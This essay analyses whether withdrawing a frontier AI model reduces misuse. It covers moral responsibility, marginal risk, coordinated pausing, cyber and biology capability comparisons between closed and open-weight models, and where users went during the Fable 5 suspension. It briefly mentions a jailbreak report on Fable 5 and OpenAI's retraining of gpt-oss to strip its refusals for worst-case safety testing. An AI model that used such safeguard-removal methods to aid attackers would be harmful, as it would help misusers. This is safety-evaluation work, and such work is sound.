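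With even chances, the first withdrawal prevents about 3 harms and the last prevents 50. A commenter on *Marginal Risk is BS* found the same pattern in an example where three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making such a system safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

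An effect of 3 harms in 97 is small enough to overlook, and Glover thought that people often treat a small effect as if it were none. A donation during a famine will not end it, but may save a life. In Glover's best-known example, 100 villagers are each about to eat 100 beans when 100 bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager notices any one bandit's theft, but everyone goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit does a fraction of the harm, equal here to one whole lunch. He called this the principle of divisibility.

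The principle applies where many small contributions add up to a harm, even if nobody can measure each one. It does not apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, where extra votes for a candidate who has already won change nothing. If every misuser can use all five models, there is a sharp threshold between having one model available and having none. Real models are probably closer to the even-chance case, since few misusers can use all of them equally well.

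### Who is responsible for the harm

A developer's marginal contribution is the harm that occurs minus the harm that would occur without its model. If every misuser can use all five models, each developer's marginal contribution is zero, even though 100 harms occur. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a similar puzzle, in which thousands of factories spread their pollution so widely that nobody breathes more than one molecule from any one factory. One molecule seems to make no difference to anyone's health, yet many people fall ill. Kagan argues that such cases are usually misdescribed and that each act does make a difference. That may be true of the factories, but if models are perfectly interchangeable, withdrawing one makes no difference as long as another remains.

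However, a developer rarely knows what its rivals will do. Parfit handles this kind of uncertainty by multiplying the possible benefit by the chance of producing it. If each of the other four developers independently has an even chance of withdrawing, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four will. Withdrawing the developer's own model then prevents 6.25 harms on average. If defenders lose protection that would have prevented 5 harms, the withdrawal is still narrowly justified. It is not justified if the developer is sure that one rival will keep its model available.

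Another approach is to divide the harm among the developers using the Shapley value. This is the average amount of harm each model adds when the models are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order. Whichever model comes first makes the 100 harms possible, and the other four add nothing. Each model comes first in one fifth of the orders, so each developer's share is 20 harms. Unlike the marginal contributions, these shares add up to the whole harm.

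Equal shares are a poor guide to what a developer should do. Parfit shows this with two rescue missions:

- A hundred miners are trapped, and four people are enough to save them. Four others are ready to go, and a fifth person could save ten lives elsewhere. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's equal share is 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so ten people die needlessly.
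- A hundred people will die unless all four possible rescuers go, and one of the four could instead save fifty lives alone. An equal share is only 25 lives, which seems to favour leaving. But if that person leaves, a hundred people die and only fifty are saved.

The same mistakes can occur with AI models. Suppose that if one of the five models were withdrawn, defenders would lose protection that prevents 10 harms. If the other four will stay, a developer that counts its equal share of the harms, which is 20, will withdraw its model. The withdrawal prevents none of those harms and leads to 10 more. Now suppose that the other four have already gone, and that if the last model were withdrawn, defenders would lose protection that prevents 50 harms. A developer that still counts only its original share of 20 will keep the model available, although withdrawing it would prevent 100 harms. Parfit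 corrects equal shares by counting each person's effect on everyone else's share, which gives that person's marginal contribution. Kagan objects more generally that we can't infer from someone's share of a group's results what that person's own action changed.

Another approach holds each developer responsible as a member of a group that together causes the harm. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* took this view of a case in which two gunmen shoot a man simultaneously and either shot would have killed him. Neither gunman makes the outcome worse, but together they do. Parfit later changed his mind. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, concluded that nobody needs to appeal to the effects of what a group does in order to decide how to act. On this later view, a group may have acted wrongly because it could have produced a better outcome. But only individuals make decisions, and each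 should do what has the best expected results given what the others are likely to do.

Kagan raises a practical difficulty for group responsibility. If the five developers together have a duty to stop, it is unclear what one of them should do when the other four refuse, especially if withdrawing alone would do harm. A lone withdrawal may do harm by sending misusers to a model with weaker safeguards. It would then be best if all the developers withdrew, second best if none did, and worse if only some did. Parfit's draft discusses the philosopher Donald Regan's two-person case, which has the same structure. Parfit argues that if two people each know that the other wants the best result, each should expect the other to aim for it. Competing companies have less reason to expect this of each other.

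Parfit's later view implies that a developer deciding whether to withdraw should estimate its marginal contribution, including the chance that rivals will follow. Shares and group membership are more useful when a court has to decide who pays for harm that has already happened. Williams and colleagues describe a person who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill even without its failings, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of the operators liable. A developer may therefore bear some responsibility for harm that its withdrawal would not have prevented, although Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis.

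### The moving baseline

The set of rival models, treated as fixed so far, grows in practice, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a broad consensus that the risks of greater openness in AI should be judged by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still presents this as one approach, but warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even if each looks acceptable.

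Suppose that a developer may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 5%. Ten releases that each add the full 5% raise the risk by 63% in total (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A single release that added 63% would fail the test. *Marginal Risk is BS* objects that developers can pass such tests by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. It also argues that risk rises faster with more developers, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month together add about 10%.

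The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledged this problem in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, calling it "risk creep". Williams and colleagues add that standards can also collapse suddenly if one careless developer releases a poorly protected model and the others use it as their new baseline.

The drift also weakens the case for withdrawal. After the ten releases, withdrawing the newest model lowers the risk from 1.63 to 1.55 times the original level, a reduction of less than 5%. A developer that considered the increase too small to prevent the release can also consider the reduction too small to justify a withdrawal. The same reasoning applies to each of the other nine models in turn.

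An alternative is to measure every model against a fixed point, such as the technology available in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could handicap developers who follow it while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in threats that have nothing to do with AI. A fixed standard could also block a model that adds no risk. If five equivalent models are already on sale, a sixth may fail the test even though anyone it would have helped can use the other five. This is a good reason not to judge a single model by a fixed standard alone, but it does not solve the compounding problem.

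Risk compounds when a standard allows an increase each time, but a relative standard need not allow any increase. Williams and colleagues mention a principle from European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. In theory, risk does not rise under such a rule. But tests of AI models may not be precise enough to detect a 5% increase, so a rule against any measurable increase could still let risk rise gradually.

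*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Both baselines are useful for decisions about withdrawal. In the example where every misuser can use all five models, one developer can prevent none of the harm by withdrawing its model alone, but all five can prevent 100 units by withdrawing together. If a developer reports only that its own withdrawal would prevent no harm, a government cannot tell from the report that joint action would be worthwhile.

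### Withdrawing together

Parfit's remedy for such situations is a conditional agreement, in which each participant promises to act if all the others make the same promise. If the five developers agree to withdraw on these terms, each knows that the agreement fails unless it joins, so none can argue that its own decision makes no difference. Signing also carries little risk, because a developer has to withdraw only if all the others do.

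Parfit sees two main obstacles to agreement. Unanimity is difficult to reach in a large group, though this may be manageable with only a few leading developers. The participants also have to trust each other, because each may gain by breaking its promise once the others have kept theirs. A developer that secretly restored its model would have no competitors, so the agreement would probably need outside checks or penalties. Governments can impose these within their own countries, but Parfit notes that solutions are harder to achieve between nations, as with nuclear weapons.

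Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme for AI in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it. Other developers are told and pause related work. They all then analyse the capability, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Developers could follow the same steps for models already on sale, so that if one had a serious failure, they would suspend every model with the same failure.

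Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, submit to a common auditor whose findings trigger a pause for all of them, or be required by law to test and pause.

Competition law is a major obstacle to a joint withdrawal, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledge. Authorities are suspicious when rivals agree to restrict what they sell, because customers lose choice and may pay more. An agreement to withdraw several leading models at once would be such a restriction, whatever its purpose. Companies that decided independently would run less legal risk but would be less sure that the others would follow. A legal requirement to withdraw the models would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

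Any scheme also has to account for models outside it. If four of the five developers withdraw their models and every misuser can use the fifth, the withdrawals prevent no harm. If misusers have only an even chance of being able to use each model, the four withdrawals reduce the harm from 96.9 to 50. A partial agreement can therefore be worthwhile, but its value depends heavily on how many misusers can use the remaining models.

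Downloaded weights are the hardest case, because a promise to act only when every comparable model is offline can never take effect once one of those models has open weights. Developers could limit the condition to closed models and ask hosting sites to remove the open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but that determined ones can still find copies elsewhere. If removal cut a misuser's chance of using the last model from 50% to 20%, the harm in the example would fall from 50 to 20.

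Coordination therefore works best before anyone publishes comparable weights. The same report estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so developers who wanted to withdraw a new capability together might have only a few months to agree.

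## Tests of whether the remaining models are comparable

Testers can check a developer's claim that its rivals' models are comparable by giving several models the same work. In the 2026 tests, results varied by task. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report on Fable 5. But the Mythos models were well ahead of the others at building attacks on difficult targets. Open-weight models were mostly four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

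### What a fair comparison needs

The models must attempt the same task, preferably one that a misuser would want done, and the task must be hard enough to show differences in ability. Early comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often used cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on which both models scored near the maximum, so the two looked equal. Once harder benchmarks became available, the research organisation Epoch AI found a large gap between the models (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

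Testers also need to put the same effort into each model. A model's score depends on its instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and the amount of text it may process, and extra training can raise the score further. If a tester works harder on one model than on the others, part of the difference in scores comes from that work.

Finally, testers should use the versions of the models that users can access. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the capabilities of closed models without their usual filters, so that refusals do not lower the scores. These scores indicate what a complete jailbreak might unlock, but they overstate what an ordinary customer can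 get. For an open-weight model the difference is small, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made a detailed comparison of this kind in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Attackers can retrain such models, so testing them as released would have revealed little about the worst misuse. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the larger model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have built such a model from scratch.

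The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, some of which required finding errors they had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

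They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, they also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models. On the four main biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but mostly by small margins, with a clear lead only at troubleshooting experiments. In cybersecurity it never did better than o3, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little risk and released it.

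Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, which made the comparison uneven. An attacker could have retrained a rival open-weight model in the same way, so the tests probably overstated what gpt-oss added. They acknowledged this. The error is a cautious one when deciding whether to release a model, but when deciding whether to withdraw one, it would make the model look harder to replace than it is and exaggerate the risk avoided by removing it.

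The findings are now out of date. In July 2026 an open-weight model completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help, as described below.

### Anthropic's tests of the jailbreak report

Anthropic's comparison, published on 30 June 2026, covered much less. Amazon had reported that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic had released in October 2025.

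If these results are right, misusers who wanted only what the jailbreak had produced did not need Fable 5. They could have used Kimi K2.7 even if every closed model had gone offline.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. It had reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, but it presents the comparison between models as its own work. Anthropic reports that CAISI judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably, but that judgement is about how hard the model is to jailbreak, not whether other models can do the same tasks. Anthropic does not say that CAISI, Amazon or anyone else repeated the comparison. Its post also omits the prompts and the number of attempts each model needed, which another tester would need. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is a poorer substitute than one that finds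 it every time.

Some outside evidence makes the claim plausible. Epoch AI cites the security company AISLE, which says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so this is weaker evidence than a repeat of Anthropic's tests would be.

The comparison also covered only what Amazon's technique had produced, whereas OpenAI had tried to elicit gpt-oss's maximum capabilities before comparing it with other models.

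### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic claims that Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5, is the best model for finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's results are consistent with that claim because the tasks in Amazon's report were far easier than what Mythos 5 can do. Epoch AI separates two skills that an attacker needs, discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it).

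The evidence that Mythos Preview leads in exploit development is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Mythos Preview's lead in discovering vulnerabilities is less certain, since no available benchmark is hard enough to measure it. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which is widely used and heavily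 checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the gap between models depends on the task. It used two benchmarks to compare GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with leading closed models whose filters were off. One measures how far a model gets in building exploits for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and the other consists of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

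| Model | Exploit development | Capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on the challenges, where the five-point difference is within the margin of error, but it scored 16 points lower on exploit development. Someone who had lost access to an unfiltered Mythos model could therefore have switched to an unfiltered GPT-5.5 without losing much capability on tasks like the challenges, but not on exploit development.

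The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. One of its simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports results from May 2026 in which Mythos Preview completed the simulation in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models confidently, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of comparisons. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. AISI also found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level security tasks, which no model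 could complete before April 2025.

Most of these results are for Mythos Preview, because few outsiders had tested Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored somewhat higher than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's launch figures, which Epoch AI quotes. On the security company Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 37% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29% and Opus 4.8 in 17%.

Fable 5's customers could not normally use it to build exploits, because its filters blocked such requests. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after Anthropic shut Fable 5 down. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to help with ten exploit-development tasks that lacked such a purpose. So a misuser without a jailbreak for Fable 5 would probably have found GLM-5.2 more useful for building exploits, even though it was far less capable than the model underlying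 Fable 5.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by finding a closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its general index of AI ability. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule shortens the estimated lag, because an open-weight model can count as having caught up with a lower estimated score if the difference is not statistically significant. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag would have been six months. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

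AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated network attacks. It estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The table shows its main results alongside CAISI's, which come from testing GLM-5.2 on different tasks.

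| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| UK, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| US, cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
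| US, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag in the simulated network attack was longer than the range of 4 to 7 months, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had never led the field in cybersecurity. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few simulations and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their results.

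Moonshot AI released its next model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights later that month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models. In "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, about two months after AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The simulation has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so success suggests only that a model could attack a small, weakly defended network.

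The gap was wider in exploit development. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models developed such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws in the benchmark, and Kimi K3 developed none.

The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which in October 2026 put the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index. Epoch AI also reported that month that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Working backwards from a published fix is easier than starting without one, but an attacker can now do it with a model that nobody can withdraw.

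Many of these comparisons rely on public benchmarks, which may understate how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI says that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

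### Tests in biology

These lags may not apply to biological weapons, and AISI warns against extending its cybersecurity results to other fields. CAISI included biology in its July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2, but it measured willingness to help more than ability. It asked several models sensitive biological questions, leaving the models' safeguards in place. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

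The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. Someone seeking harmful help who switched to GLM-5.2 would probably get fewer refusals but might get worse advice. OpenAI's older study of gpt-oss came closer to measuring useful help, by comparing models' ability to troubleshoot experiments and their knowledge of practical details that are hard to find in print.

On a difficult multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91%, Mythos Preview 93% and GPT-5.5 96%. All four scores are close to the maximum, so the test could hide large differences between the models, as the older cybersecurity benchmarks did. The test is also weak evidence of whether a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. These results therefore cannot establish whether someone trying to make a biological weapon would find GLM-5.2 an adequate substitute.

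### What a lag means for a withdrawal

The lag before open-weight models catch up limits how long a withdrawal can keep an ability from people who can run them. The lag starts when the developer releases the model, so a later withdrawal gains less time. For example, Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 had about the same cyber ability in June. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 in July would not have delayed misusers who could run GLM-5.2. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, so nearly the whole lag remained.

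According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 could already do the simple tasks in Amazon's report, so there was no lag on those. The lag in exploit development at the level of Mythos was longer than the 19-day suspension. Kimi K3 was still far behind when it came out two weeks after Fable 5 returned.

Open-weight models may take longer than the average lag to match a model that was unusually far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026, so an average closed leader would have reached its level in about November 2026. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months later, a rough projection is that they will match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. This is uncertain because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 mark the start of a faster trend. The October estimate for GLM-5.3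 may point to an earlier date, since its lag of 6 to 7 months, counted back from the estimate's publication, falls between mid-March and mid-April 2026, a range that includes Mythos Preview's release on 7 April.

A substitute may also be cheaper once it arrives. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A misuser could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would probably get less far.

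Rival closed models can shorten the delay much further. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 did at least as well on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges. Misusers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards would have had a substitute for that kind of work in about two weeks, rather than the several months that the open-weight lag suggests.

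## Where users went when a model was withdrawn

Tests can show which models could replace a withdrawn one, but users may choose other models or stop using AI for the work they used it for. Researchers have tracked what users did in two cases, the suspension of Fable 5 and Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Most of the evidence concerns programmers, because many work on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code that keeps a public, dated record of their activity.

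Other closures provide much less evidence. Forristal's *The AI graveyard* lists AI products that companies have shut down, including OpenAI's video-sharing app Sora in March 2026, but gives no figures on where their users went. Sora had also struggled to keep users, so the people who lost it may not resemble those who suddenly lost a model they had just taken up. Caswell's *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026) reports that some retired models disappear from the app but keep running behind the scenes, so it can be unclear whether a retired model is gone.

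### Fable 5's users on GitHub

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed programmers who had used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On GitHub, programmers propose changes to a project's code by opening a pull request, which someone with permission can merge. Claude Code can credit the model that helped write the code, and some pull request descriptions repeat this credit. Hua found 297 programmers who had credited Fable 5 at least once during its first three days on sale, and compared them with 8,908 who had credited Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

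The Fable 5 users changed models within a day of the order. While Fable 5 was on sale, it appeared in 82.3% of their pull requests that credited Claude. During the suspension, it appeared in 0.9%, and Opus 4.8 appeared in 74.6%. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, it appeared in 26.9%.

Hua's data support a narrower claim than the conclusion that most former Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8. The percentages cover only pull requests that credit some version of Claude, so they leave out programmers who moved to a rival's tool. Suppose the former Fable 5 users wrote 100 pull requests with AI help during the suspension, half with Claude and half with a rival's model. Hua's method would still give Opus 4.8 a share of about 75%, when its true share would be about 37%.

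Hua also collected every pull request that these programmers opened, whether or not it credited an AI model. Of the 253 who were active during the suspension, only 84 credited Claude at all. The group credited Claude on 6.7% of its pull requests before Fable 5 came out, 16.5% while the model was first on sale, and 6.7% during the suspension. The drop may not mean that programmers left Claude, since they may simply have tried the new model eagerly for three days, labelled more of their work than usual, and then gone back to their old habits. Some may equally have taken work to a rival, which these records could not show.

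The sample also covers only a small part of Claude Code's users, since Hua estimates that about 1% of merged pull requests written with Claude Code name the model in their description. Pull requests that name the model were merged about as often as others, but people who leave the name in may differ in other ways, including how readily they try a competitor.

Fable 5's share after its return was low partly because one programmer used a custom footer that credited Claude without naming a model. This person's pull requests made up more than a quarter of the group's total in those two weeks. Without them, Fable 5's share would have been about 37%, still less than half its share before the suspension. Several things could explain the remaining drop. Anthropic let subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, it had just released another model, Sonnet 5, and its new filter sent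 more coding requests to Opus 4.8. Some programmers had probably also found that Opus 4.8 was good enough.

### How well Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5

To see whether the programmers got less done without Fable 5, Hua measured how many of their pull requests were merged within seven days. To separate the effect of losing Fable 5 from everything else that changed between June and July, Hua used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Fable 5 users over the same days. This gives the effect of the suspension only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

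The design produces two estimates, one for losing Fable 5 and one for regaining it:

effect of access = (β₁ + β₃) / 2

β₁ is how much higher the merge rate was in the three days before the suspension than during it, and β₃ is how much higher it was in the two weeks afterwards than during it, both adjusted for the comparison group. Their average was 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so access to Fable 5 may have made no difference to the merge rate, and a gain of more than about four points is unlikely.

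When Fable 5 was available, the programmers used it for only some of their pull requests. Hua adjusted for this and estimated a gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used it, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The group also did not slow down during the suspension. Each programmer opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

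A merge is a weak test of quality, however. More than 90% of the group's pull requests were merged in every period, which left little room for a better model to improve the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, their authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore shows mainly that the author was satisfied, not whether they spent an extra hour correcting the older model's mistakes. Hua found that programmers later reversed 0.3% of merged changes for both models, but such reversals are too rare to reveal much.

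The result also depends somewhat on how much each programmer counts. The main estimate gives most weight to the programmers who open the most pull requests. When Hua included all pull requests and weighted every programmer equally, the estimated gain from Fable 5 was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.1. This was the only alternative estimate to reach statistical significance, and with so many checks, one such result could be chance. Still, the typical user may have lost a little when the model was withdrawn.

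Five ordinary upgrades in 2026 had similar results. When programmers moved to a newer Claude model, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), although the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard set of programming tasks. Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on that test. Hua suggests that programmers mostly give AI models work that the older model can already do, so the extra ability goes unused.

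If Hua is right, these programmers lost little from the withdrawal, and Opus 4.8 was an adequate substitute for most of what they did. The result does not extend to harder work such as building exploits, where Opus 4.8 was well behind Mythos Preview in CAISI's tests. Security teams with similarly difficult tasks may therefore have lost much more than the programmers in Hua's sample.

### Traffic through OpenRouter

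Some of the moves that Hua could not see might appear in data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis*, a self-published post on the website yage.ai from July 2026, used OpenRouter's daily figures to examine who had gained from the suspension. The post measured traffic in prompt tokens, the small units of text that users send to a model. The table gives each developer's share for the weeks around the shutdown on 12 June.

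| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

According to *Quantitative Analysis*, Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 points and GLM took most of it. The table shows Anthropic's share falling and GLM's rising, but it gives little reason to think the suspension caused either change.

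How much of OpenRouter's traffic share Anthropic lost depends on the starting week. The post measures from the week of Fable 5's launch, when interest was unusually high. The fall is only 1.5 points if measured from the week before. Total traffic was also growing, so Anthropic's own traffic rose even as its share fell, from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to about 5.6 trillion in the last week of June. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that had no model suspended, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks in which Anthropic lost 3.1, so swings of this size apparently happen on OpenRouter without any withdrawal.

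GLM's rise from zero is also partly an artefact, because the weekly shares seem to count only the new GLM-5.2. According to the post's own daily figures, the older GLM-5.1 was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, between 1% and 2% of all traffic. With both models included, GLM rose from about 1.5% to about 7%, which is still a large increase.

GLM's traffic fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day from 13 to 15 June, straight after the shutdown. It should have risen then if people who had lost Fable 5 were turning to GLM. Traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the next day. GLM-5.2 also cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5 and would have attracted customers even without the suspension. The suspension may have added to its success, since people without Fable 5 had more reason to try a new coding model,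 but these figures can't separate that effect from the effect of the launch.

GLM's growth was also not unusual for a Chinese model. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese developers of open models had driven a nearly threefold increase in OpenRouter's traffic since March, and accounted for more than half of that traffic by June. The trend began well before Fable 5 was suspended.

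OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of the people who lost Fable 5. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art, mostly much cheaper ones. People who use a service with hundreds of models can switch between them with very little effort, unlike a company that has built its software around Claude. Most of Anthropic's customers, including subscribers to its own apps, do not appear in the data.

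Token counts are also hard to compare across models, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. *Quantitative Analysis* gives about 42,000 tokens for GLM-5.2, 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. A customer who moved from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 and did the same amount of work might therefore appear to have cut their usage by more than half. OpenAI's small gain in the table could understate how many people moved to its models.

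OpenAI may have gained more users after Fable 5 came back. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote on 12 July that OpenAI was winning users simply because people were unsure how long they would have access to Fable 5. By then the uncertainty was about Anthropic's subscription plans, since the company kept postponing the date when it would remove Fable 5 from them. An OpenAI employee had just announced six million active users. But OpenAI had also temporarily lifted a usage limit and released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Willison considered in the same class as Fable 5. Both may also have attracted users.

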